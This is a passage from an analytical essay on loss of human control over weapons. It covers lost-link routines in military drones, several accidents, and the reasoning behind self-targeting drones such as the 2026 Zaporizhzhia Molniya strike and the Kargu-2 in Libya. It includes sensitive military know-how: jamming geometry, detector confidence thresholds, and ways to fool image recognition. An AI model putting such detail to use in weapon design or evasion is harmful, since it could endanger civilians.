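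Suspicion fell on software at first because the gun was computerised. Richard Young, the head of a defence electronics company, told ITWeb that he could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. His company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence artillery in the mid-1990s, and during firing trials he had seen a gun go out of control several times. The testers strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon had warned the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. South Africa was under an arms embargo at the time, and Oerlikon took no part in the upgrade.

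In January 2008 the army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, the board found a broken connection between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side, and a selector lever that, judging by its name, switches between hand and motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. Engelbrecht reports that the police also ruled out a software fault.

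The mechanical explanation is much stronger. Inspectors found broken parts, whereas Young's evidence came from trials about ten years earlier. Lekota also said that the guns were in manual mode that day. In that mode the crew sights the gun on its target and then clamps the barrel in place, while in electric mode the barrel moves within limits set by a computer. Because the crew had just resumed firing, the gun only had to turn unexpectedly to cause the accident, without any false command to fire. Within a week of the accident, a weapons expert from Jane's had reached a similar view, calling the accident "not a robot gone out of control", but in Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) he suggested a different mechanism, a jammed shell that set off other ammunition.

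A broken gearbox connection does not explain why nothing stopped the swing. Young later argued that end-stops, physical blocks that keep a gun within its permitted arc, would have halted it and cut its power. His information suggested that they were not in place, which he called negligence, although the army and police had found none. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, similarly asked why the gun's static safety pins had not held it. The army had finished its report but would not publish it, and Lekota's successor told parliament only that the head of the defence force would brief her on the findings if she asked. Software is an unlikely cause, but it is still unclear whether somebody left out a basic precaution.

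The board also learned that a pin had failed on a similar gun in another country. According to Lekota, the manufacturer had not reported this to South Africa or explained how to correct the fault. An army may not know what to look for when it inspects its own guns unless others tell it about their accidents.

### What a drone does when the link breaks

The crew at Lohatlha were on or beside their gun, but a drone's operator may be thousands of kilometres away. Designers must therefore decide in advance what the drone will do if the radio link fails.

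The link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the craft, and a downlink, which carries video and data on the craft's position and condition back to the operator. Typically, the onboard computer checks that valid messages keep arriving on the uplink. When they stop, it starts a timer, and if the timer runs out it declares a lost link and begins a stored routine. A timer set too short will trigger the routine when a steep turn briefly blocks the antenna, while one set too long will leave the craft following its last command after circumstances have changed.

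This check does not detect a failed downlink. Operators may then be flying the aircraft without receiving data from it, while its computer detects no fault. A U.S. Department of Defense accident report describes an MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, whose ground station lost the downlink on final approach because another MQ-9 on the ground was transmitting at high power. The aircraft crashed. Its pilot had earlier updated the "emergency mission", the stored plan for such situations, and tried to send it to the aircraft. Crews have to keep these plans current because a route that was safe at take-off may not be safe three hours later.

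Most routines combine several responses. A drone might broadcast an emergency code to air traffic controllers, circle for a set time in case the link returns, and then fly to a recovery point and land.

| Response | Why designers choose it | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Circle and wait | Most breaks are short | Uses up fuel and may keep the craft within range of a jammer or enemy guns |
| Return to base | Saves the craft | Needs reliable navigation; may cross friendly air defences or lead the enemy to the launch site |
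| Land, ditch or stop | Ends the journey quickly | May hit people below, block others' path or let the enemy capture the craft |
| Continue the mission | Keeps jamming from defeating it | Nobody can call off an attack if the facts change |
| Self-destruct | Keeps the craft out of enemy hands | Drops debris; a false alarm, or deliberate jamming, can destroy a sound craft |

In September 2020 an MQ-9A had just touched down at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait when another unit tried to launch a drone on the same frequency. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED*, the landing aircraft received two uplink signals at once, lost its own, and began turning left. Its lost-link procedure then tried to bring the engine to full power and take off again, and the aircraft ran off the runway, at a cost of about $42 million. Climbing would gain time for an aircraft already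 in the air. The procedure worked as designed, but its designers had apparently not allowed for a link that failed during the landing roll.

### The Fire Scout

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed helicopter that the US Navy was testing for surveillance. On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with one about 75 minutes after it took off from the Patuxent River air station in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it veered north-west and flew into the restricted airspace around Washington.

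The operators restored the link by switching to a second ground control station, then brought the helicopter back to a nearby airfield. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reported that contact was lost for about 20 minutes and that the helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital. ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) reported that contact was lost for roughly 30 minutes and that the aircraft was apparently unarmed.

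Meanwhile, air defence commanders were considering what to do if the operators failed. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who oversaw the air defence of the United States, described the choice in Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010). The commanders could let the helicopter run out of fuel and hope it came down in a farmer's field, or shoot it down and risk dropping the wreckage on a populated area. They were about to scramble F-16s when the link came back, though Winnefeld said they were "not close" to firing. It helped that controllers could identify the helicopter from the lost-communications code it was still broadcasting.

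The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" and said it had developed a fix. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) added the plausible detail that a command had apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and caused it to drop the routine. Engineers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on which of two events comes first. Testers easily miss such faults because the two events may have to occur within a fraction of a second of each other. The Navy's Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours without a similar incident.

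Accounts differ on what the routine should have done. According to Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace*, the helicopter should have landed, while The Register compared it with drones that circle in place. The Navy's account is the most authoritative, and it says the helicopter should have flown back to the airfield and landed there.

The Fire Scout was out of control for twenty minutes and did no damage, whereas the gun at Lohatlha killed nine people in about a second. Scharre's idea of damage potential explains the difference, because it depends on the weapon's power and rate of fire as well as how long the machine is out of control. The Fire Scout's designers planned versions that could carry rockets or missiles. Arming it would have made a crash more dangerous, but losing its link would still not have enabled it to pick a target.

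Sometimes operators cannot restore the link from a second station. The Register also describes an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety routine, so an American fighter had to shoot it down before it crossed the border.

### The drone boats

Stopping is not always safe for a boat, although it is safer than for an aircraft in flight. In July 2025, the Navy was demonstrating two autonomous boats from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, off California when one stalled. Reuters, which obtained videos of the test, reported that officials were still trying to fix a software glitch when the other boat hit the idle one, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. DroneXL (2025) identifies the moving boat as BlackSea's.

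The footage shows the black boat approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The stall alone would have delayed the Navy a little. The boats collided because neither the second boat's software nor anyone supervising it avoided the stalled boat. It is unclear whether the software failed to detect the stalled boat or detected it and did not turn.

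In another test a few weeks earlier, a support boat had capsized and thrown its captain into the water. Both accidents probably had causes beyond software glitches, although an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) attributes them to glitches. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) also lists communication failures and human error, and mentions poor coordination between the boats' onboard systems and external software. Reuters reported that the Pentagon had paused a contract for autonomy software with the defence company L3Harris.

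These boats had more autonomy than the gun or the helicopter, and the accidents happened in the open sea while Navy staff watched. But a craft could be good at avoiding a stationary boat and bad at deciding whether a boat is hostile, or the reverse.

### The S-70 over Ukraine

The S-70 Okhotnik is a Russian stealth drone designed to fly alongside the crewed Su-57 fighter. It is about the size of a fighter jet and weighs more than 20 tonnes. On 5 October 2024, one was flying with a Russian jet, apparently an Su-57, towards Ukrainian-held territory near Kostiantynivka. People on the ground saw one vapour trail split in two. The jet then destroyed the drone with a missile.

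The best-supported explanation for the shootdown is that the Russians had lost control of the drone and did not want Ukraine to capture it. According to Euromaidan Press' *UK intel*, the British defence ministry judged this likely and thought Russia had waited until the last moment to fire, after exhausting its attempts to regain control. Kyiv Post cites reported radio intercepts, according to which the drone malfunctioned, the Su-57's pilot could not restore the radio connection, and controllers ordered the pilot to fire. Later evidence is against a same-day account, mentioned in DefenseMirror's *Russian S-70 "Okhotnik" Heavy Stealth Drone Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2024), that a Ukrainian fighter shot down the drone.

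Nobody has established why control failed. Analysts quoted in the BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* thought that Ukrainian jamming was possible. Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, reports that unnamed Russian officials spoke of a malfunction on a test flight. Jennings also notes that the wreckage included part of a glide bomb, which suggests a combat mission rather than a test, though the drone could still have malfunctioned. Jamming alone would not fully explain the failure, because a drone that only loses its link should circle or go home. This one flew on across the front, so its lost-link routine, its navigation or something else aboard probably failed too.

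Shooting the drone down kept Ukrainian forces from capturing it intact, but it fell well inside territory they held, and they took the wreckage away to study.

The S-70 is the only one of the four machines that its own side had advertised as able to attack autonomously. Frontliner's *The downed Russian Sukhoi S-70 Okhotnik-B drone in Ukraine* reports that a defence ministry official, Aleksey Krivoruchko, had promised artificial intelligence and an autonomous attack capability. The aviation expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi told the BBC that the wreckage might show whether the drone had radars for finding targets or whether people had programmed its weapons with coordinates. Russia's announcement is weak evidence that the drone could attack autonomously, since governments tend to exaggerate new weapons, and the drone attacked nothing after it went astray.

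### Why jamming favours more autonomy

A jammer drowns out the operator's signal with a stronger one on the same frequencies. Suppose that the operator's transmitter and the jammer have equal power and similar antennas, and that nothing blocks either signal. Received power falls with the square of distance, so at the drone

jammer's signal ÷ operator's signal = (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)².

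If the operator is 10 kilometres from the target and the jammer is beside it, the two signals are equally strong when the drone is halfway there. One kilometre from the target, the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the operator's, and at 100 metres it is about 9,800 times as strong. Using ten times as much power for the operator's signal only moves the point where the signals are equal from 5 kilometres to about 2.4 kilometres from the target. Radios can tolerate some jamming, for example by hopping between frequencies, but the link is still most likely to fail near the target, when the operator would be making the final decision.

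A drone that turns back whenever this happens is safe but easy to defeat, because the enemy can protect a target with a transmitter. Designers therefore have a strong military reason to let the drone continue. The smallest step in that direction is *last-mile autonomy*, in which software steers the drone through the final seconds to a target that a person has already chosen. The weapon remains semi-autonomous, but the operator can no longer call off the attack the way the F-15E crew did over Serbia. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, long enough for a civilian to walk into view.

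If the jamming starts further from the target, the software has to do more, such as finding the target again among similar vehicles after it drives behind a building. If the link breaks before the operator has chosen a target, the drone must either abandon the attack or select a target itself, and selecting one would make it an autonomous weapon. Each of these steps addresses the same communications problem, so a designer can get from the first to the last without intending to build a weapon that selects its own targets.

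Jamming gives armies a reason to let drones attack without a human command, but they have alternatives. Software that navigates without a radio link or satellite signals can also fly a drone home instead of letting it attack. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect, though the cable limits their range and can snag or break. Commanders can also give a drone fixed coordinates before launch, which works for a bridge but not for a moving truck. Each alternative reduces range or flexibility or means missing some opportunities to attack, and an army that accepts those limits cannot make its opponent accept them too. Some designers have instead left out the radio, which gives an enemy no link to jam but also leaves no link through which anyone could stop the drone.

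## The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

One of these drones without a radio killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Its operators had sent it towards a petrol station, where its onboard software was to choose a target. Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, using accounts from Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Few attacks by autonomous weapons have left as much physical evidence. But the drone hit a wall on its way to the station, so it is hard to say how much its autonomy contributed to the deaths.

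### The attack

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft of plywood and foam that Russia builds in large numbers as a flying bomb. A pilot normally steers it by radio. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, about six Molniyas flew into the city together that day, none of them transmitting, and headed for a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front line. Near the station, the software was meant to choose an exact target, most likely the propane tanks.

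One drone hit the wall of an apartment building instead and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

The first official account was slightly different. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said that day that a drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars there, according to Glavcom's *Російський дрон вдарив по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. He reported two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The third victim presumably died later. The difference in location matters more, because a drone that reached the station's grounds would have come closer to working as intended. But The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* describes the building as near the station, so the governor may have given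 a rough location.

### What the wreckage shows

There is fairly strong evidence that nobody was flying the drone. Ukrainian air defence crews detected no radio signals from the group of drones, which had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also emit no radio signals, but it would carry a spool of cable that investigators would be unlikely to miss.

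A drone without a pilot doesn't necessarily choose its own target. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the investigation, explains that it could follow a programmed route using methods that aircraft autopilots have used for decades. The investigators argued that such a drone would not need the Nvidia Jetson Orin computer they had found, but a designer might have fitted the computer only for navigation. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course without satellite signals.

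The code is better evidence. The computer's memory was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could read which types of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. The code shows what the drone could attack but not what it detected in its last seconds, which may be why the officials called propane tanks only the most likely target. The lack of encryption is odd, because the designers apparently wanted to protect their work. Three days after the attack, Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reported that another Molniya of this kind had a charge that would destroy it if anyone opened the top cover.

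It is also unclear how much of this evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Kramer attributes the unencrypted chip to the attack itself. But the two drones that officials showed to reporters had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, and the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Nvidia identified the computers from photographs, which could not show what software ran on them. They are consumer products that cost as little as $249, so even a poorly funded group could afford one.

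Russia has not publicly acknowledged the attack, according to Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*. Almost everything known about the software comes from Ukrainian officials and the specialists who examined the drones, and Ukraine is at war with the country it accuses. Still, the Ukrainian account is specific and has been consistent. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, described a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no antenna weeks before the investigation appeared. If Ukraine released the code, outside experts could check the rest of the account.

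Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a Washington think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with a self-targeting system killing civilians. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a possible earlier case from May 2025, in which seven V2Us, an earlier type of Russian attack drone, left their planned mission after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, then circled and attacked. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in the next two months still contained mobile-phone modems, so an operator may have been involved in that attack. No operator could have been involved in the Zaporizhzhia attack after the drone was launched.

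### How software recognises a propane tank

Engineers train an image detector on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around each object of interest and labelled it "propane tank" or "military truck". The detector is a neural network, and its guesses at boxes and labels are more or less random at first. After each guess, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to bring the next guess closer to the correct answer. Eventually those numbers capture the combinations of edges, textures and shapes that tend to go with each label. Engineers normally stop adjusting the numbers before a flight, and the network then applies them to each camera frame.

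CSIS reports that the V2U, which carries the same Nvidia computer, runs a detector called YOLOv5. YOLO stands for "you only look once", because the network processes a whole frame in one pass, which is fast enough for a small computer in flight. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The Molniya may use a different detector, but most detectors work in broadly this way.

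The designers choose a confidence threshold, and the software ignores any box that scores below it. A lower threshold detects more real targets but also lets in more false ones. Suppose a drone searching for propane tanks passes 95 objects that look vaguely like them, such as water butts and white vans. At a low threshold, it recognises 90 per cent of real tanks and mistakes 1 per cent of the lookalikes for tanks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^95, or about 62 per cent. A higher threshold might let through only one lookalike in a thousand, which would cut that chance to 9 per cent. But the drone might recognise only 60 per cent of real tanks.

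A one-way drone's first false detection ends the flight with an explosion in the wrong place. Missing the target isn't safe either, because a drone that finds nothing will eventually come down somewhere in the city with a live warhead. A designer who wants a hit from every flight has good reason to set the detection threshold low. Requiring the same detection in several consecutive frames would remove momentary errors, but a water butt that looks like a tank in one frame will probably look like one in the next.

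The confidence score is also easy to misread. It reflects how well an image matches patterns from training, so it can be a poor guide in scenes unlike the training images. The network may match an unfamiliar object to a known category, sometimes with a high score, as happened with the static and wavy lines in the experiment Scharre described. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained in virtual reality. Simulation gives engineers as many labelled images as they want, but its light, dirt, smoke and motion blur never exactly match those of a real city. If every simulated tank is white and stands on grey concrete, the network may learn to use the concrete to identify tanks.

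Zaporizhzhia's defenders are trying to exploit this weakness. They have put up plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The sheeting may save the tanks, but a drone that fails to recognise them could hit something else nearby.

Targets are also hard to recognise from a distance. In 2025 a Ukrainian developer said that the cameras on small piloted attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). Geometry explains much of this. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and the detector works on an image 640 pixels wide, the image covers about 577 metres at that distance, so a two-metre tank is only two pixels across. At 50 metres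 the tank is 22 pixels across, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers those 50 metres in under two seconds. That leaves a fixed-wing aircraft, which can't hover, little time to avoid a building. Sharper cameras and zoom lenses help. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones that had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres.

Engineers can improve a detector by retraining it on images from new conditions, and CSIS describes a Russian system, Mushtra-E, that automates this retraining for military drones. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, thinks the Russians are using attacks on the city to find and correct errors. Because the drones have no data link, the Russians have to learn the results in other ways. Their reconnaissance drones can film the strikes, and Ukrainians believe that spies in the city report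 the damage. Those sources would show that a drone had hit a wall, but not what its detector had found or what score it had assigned, so some of the corrections will be guesses.

### The difference from last-mile autonomy

The ordinary Molniya already has last-mile autonomy. Once its operator locks on to a target, the software tracks the target from frame to frame as a high-contrast patch of the image. According to CSIS, it does not classify the target as a tank, a truck or anything else.

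Tracking can also go wrong. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle chosen by its operator, but the software lost track of it and the drone veered off at the last moment, hitting a pile of debris. In Zaporizhzhia, people chose a petrol station and a type of object, but nobody looked through the camera at a particular tank and whoever was beside it.

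This makes the Zaporizhzhia drone autonomous under the American definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross has a similar definition, and adds that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The Russian operators knew the strike would be at a particular petrol station, so they left much less to the software than someone who sends a drone to search a whole district.

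Nobody on the ground could confidently tell the two kinds of drone apart. They can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and new software could turn one into the other. Hindustan Times notes that enforcing a rule that allowed one and banned the other would probably require evidence from wreckage after an attack.

### Was it an unintended engagement?

The Russians who launched the drone meant to hit a petrol station. Air defence officials in Zaporizhzhia told Kramer that Russia had been testing its self-targeting drones on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres, for reasons that are not clear. Russia was also attacking petrol stations with other weapons. Channel 24's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* lists strikes on stations in Zaporizhzhia, Sumy, Izium and Kharkiv between 4 and 6 July, and UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026) describes a further drone attack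 in Zaporizhzhia that killed one person. The number of strikes in so few days suggests that Russia was targeting petrol stations deliberately.

A petrol station can be a lawful target if an army depends on it, but Russia has not claimed that an army depended on this one. If the station was civilian, the attack was unlawful from the moment of launch, whatever was guiding the drone. Better software would not have helped, because a drone that worked perfectly would have hit propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, and the explosion might have killed more than three people.

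The only reported error was in navigation. The drone could not get past a building, which also happens to drones with pilots. The detector may have been working perfectly, and the investigators do not describe it as mistaking something else for a tank. The strike is therefore strong evidence that Russia uses self-targeting drones in a populated city, but almost no evidence about how accurately they choose targets. Minaiev's remark that "machines are making decisions to strike" is only partly right. People decided to strike and chose the location. They left the software to choose the object, but the crash determined who died, rather than the software's choice.

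Nobody could have called off the attack, because the drone had no receiver. This is the clearest difference from the F-15E over Serbia, whose crew could steer their bomb away from a church. But that crew also wanted to spare the church. People who send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city may have no such wish, and if they could have steered this one, they might well have flown it round the building and hit the station.

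This was an unintended engagement in the narrow sense that the operators presumably did not mean to hit that wall or the people beside it. But calling it an accident would be misleading, because anyone attacking a petrol station in a city must expect to kill bystanders. "Loss of control" is even less accurate, because the operators chose to give up control at launch. Gunners also give up control when they fire a shell, but they know where it is supposed to land. Requiring a human to approve every target would have made little difference if that person was willing to approve the propane tanks.

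### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Two years earlier, Ukraine may have attacked with drones that selected their own targets. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that in around 2024 a Ukrainian unit had tested ten quadcopters at the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator mode". According to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then searched an assigned area and attacked whatever their software recognised. Operators received no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones flew over afterwards and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

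Kokhanovskyy is the only source for this account, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. He sells drones, so he has a reason to make them sound formidable. But he was describing something that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits, and it would be odd to invent that at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. The date of the test is also unclear, because Glavcom places it both two years before the interview and during Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive.

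Vague language is unlikely to explain the claim. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* warns that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", but Kokhanovskyy said plainly that there was no connection to the drones.

The result is much less certain than the set-up. There is no video of the attack, and the piloted drones only found the bodies later. This part of the front was heavily contested, so many other weapons could have killed the soldiers. Even if a different drone hit each soldier and the truck, that accounts for three of the ten drones. The other seven may have crashed, hit nothing, or hit something that nobody found. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* also says it is unclear how well the drones chose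 targets compared with human pilots.

"Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of the test. If that is accurate, commanders were relying almost entirely on the choice of area to protect anyone who was not a target. This works only if everybody in the area is an enemy who is still fighting. A lost Ukrainian patrol, a civilian who had stayed behind or a Russian trying to surrender would have been in danger. In Zaporizhzhia, the software was searching for a much narrower category of object, but in a place full of civilians. Narrowing the category does little to protect people in such a place, and an area that was suitable at launch can become unsuitable during a ten-minute flight.

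The two cases also left different kinds of evidence. According to Small Wars Journal, drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the drones came down unexploded in the city, where its defenders had good reason to take them apart. Near Bakhmut, any wreckage would have been in Russian hands or on ground that neither side could safely search. Attackers may never find out what their drone did, while investigators on the side that was attacked may recover the drone but can only infer what its operators intended.

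Mykhailo Fedorov (not the governor of Zaporizhzhia), who had recently lost the post of defence minister, later told Kramer that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. That may be true, but if those drones also flew without a link, Ukraine would have needed satellites, other drones or people on the ground to know whether civilians had died.

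### Would self-targeting weapons spare civilians?

Kramer reports that some experts think AI should be mandatory in future weapons. An artillery shell or an unguided bomb falls where its path takes it, even if a bus has arrived there since it was fired or dropped. A drone with a camera and a detector can check the scene just before it strikes, and could hold off if the armoured vehicle it was looking for has gone or if it detects an ambulance nearby. It can also be more accurate than a drone with fixed coordinates, because it can follow a target that has moved. This is a good argument when the targets are vehicles with distinctive shapes in open country, particularly if the alternative is an artillery barrage.

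The check protects people only if engineers train the detector to recognise them, write a rule that stops the attack when they are present, and give the drone somewhere safe to go. The accounts of the Molniya's code mention terrain and types of target, but no such rule. Without one, the software treats people beside a propane tank as part of the background. Greater precision would have made the drone more likely to destroy the petrol station, because precision means hitting the chosen object, whether or not it is a lawful target.

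The argument also depends on what the self-targeting drone replaces. It may well be an improvement on a shell. But the AI Molniya is a version of a drone that usually has a pilot, who can see people in the video and turn away, at least until the final lock. Pilots make mistakes, and some attack civilians on purpose, so good software might do better. To find out, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths per strike for different weapons against similar targets. Single cases can't settle the question. The day before the Zaporizhzhia attack, what was probably rocket artillery destroyed the buildings of the petrol station in Izium, killing one worker and injuring four, while the small drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people without reaching the station there.

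Other objections would remain even if the software were very accurate. Rights groups and the Red Cross object to leaving a machine to apply the law of war. Gizmodo quotes a joint statement in which Amnesty International and Access Now object to the speed and scale of AI-assisted warfare as well as its errors, though the statement is about language models that propose targets, not about drones.

Self-targeting can increase the number of drones that get through, because jamming no longer stops them. If each drone that arrived killed half as many civilians, but three times as many arrived, total civilian deaths would rise by half. Cheap jammers had been protecting Ukrainian cities as well as soldiers, but Zaporizhzhia's defenders have to shoot these drones down one at a time.

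## The Kargu-2 in Libya and autonomous weapons outside regular armies

Six years before the attack in Zaporizhzhia, Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya's civil war may have attacked retreating fighters without a person choosing each target. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. In 2021, a UN panel described the case but did not establish that the drones had chosen their own targets, although news outlets announced that killer robots might have hunted people for the first time. A foreign state had supplied the drones to a weak government that relied on militias, so the case shows how hard it is to say who controls a weapon once it has changed hands.

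### What the UN panel reported

In April 2019, forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord (GNA). By the end of the year neither side could make progress. Turkey then signed a military agreement with the GNA and sent warships, air defence missiles, jamming equipment, drones and advisers. The GNA began an offensive on 27 March 2020, and by early June it had pushed Haftar's forces away from the capital.

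Kargu-2 drones appear in two paragraphs of the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel, which monitors the UN Security Council's arms embargo on Libya, wrote that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked supply convoys and Haftar's retreating forces. It said the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

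The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 attacked anyone. The second sentence describes what the drones could do without a link, but does not establish whether they had one at the time. James Vincent made a similar point in an article for The Verge, which Rešlová reprints in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for law students. The panel did not say outright that an unsupervised drone had killed anybody. Vincent took its phrase "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, but the preceding sentence is about the Pantsir air defence systems on Haftar's side, so the panel probably meant destroyed launchers. The GNA was also firing howitzers and rockets, so it is even harder to attribute a death to a particular drone.

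The date of the attack is also uncertain. Vincent placed the events in March 2020, the month the offensive began, but the panel gave no date for the attack and listed its identification of the Kargu-2 under 27 May. The panel based its account of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analysis and social media, but did not specify which of these supported the claim about data links.

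A semi-autonomous drone with last-mile autonomy can also finish its attack without a link, so "fire and forget" would describe it well. Only the word "find" implies that the software searched for a target itself. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly distinguishes recognising targets from merely tracking them, and concludes that outsiders cannot tell which the drones did. It also supposes that the drones must have failed constantly in such a complex setting. That is a reasonable guess, but the panel did not report a Kargu-2 hitting the wrong target.

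If the drones did choose their own targets, it would have been difficult for them to distinguish retreating soldiers, who are lawful targets, from those who were surrendering or badly wounded, who are not. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that image recognition may not detect an unconscious man or an internal injury. Fighters in civil wars often wear civilian clothes, so a detector trained on uniforms would miss many of them, while one trained to recognise people would detect civilians too. Nasu thinks commanders could avoid most of the danger to civilians by using such drones only where no civilians are present, but surrendering fighters would still be at risk, as they were near Bakhmut.

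### The maker's reply

STM, the Turkish state-owned company that makes the Kargu-2, denied that the drone attacks autonomously. EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator has to press a button for the drone to attack and can cancel the attack at any time beforehand. He said the drone uses autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart.

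This contradicts the panel if "find" meant what it appears to mean. But an operator can cancel an attack only while the link works, and Guleryuz's reported remarks do not cover what happens when jamming breaks it. If the drone then continues towards the target its operator picked, Guleryuz and the panel could both be roughly right.

STM had previously advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that let the drone respond to targets such as vehicles and people. Its current product page, *KARGU*, states that the operator fully performs the strike. On the same page, STM advertises software that lets a swarm of Kargus recognise and classify objects and divide tasks. These claims can both be true if the software proposes targets and a person approves them. The company had a commercial reason to exaggerate the drone's autonomy before the UN report and a diplomatic reason to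 play it down afterwards, so neither the old brochure nor the denial is strong evidence. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst whom Vincent interviewed, observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not a person is controlling it.

### Who could have given an assurance?

Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish Armed Forces have an unambiguous procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. That procedure would apply to Turkish soldiers, but the UN panel did not identify who launched the Kargu-2s. The panel wrote that Turks operated the signals intelligence equipment, and UNIDIR attributes the strike to members of the GNA. Turkish procedure would not have applied to a Libyan crew unless Turkey had made it a condition of supply and checked that the crew followed it.

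Turkey could have imposed such a condition, since the GNA depended on it for air defence, advice and ammunition. It could also have threatened to stop deliveries, because a drone that explodes on its target has to be replaced. But Turkey could not have announced the condition without acknowledging a transfer that the embargo prohibited. The panel held Turkey responsible for the Kargu-2s and complained that it had not properly answered enquiries about arms supplies.

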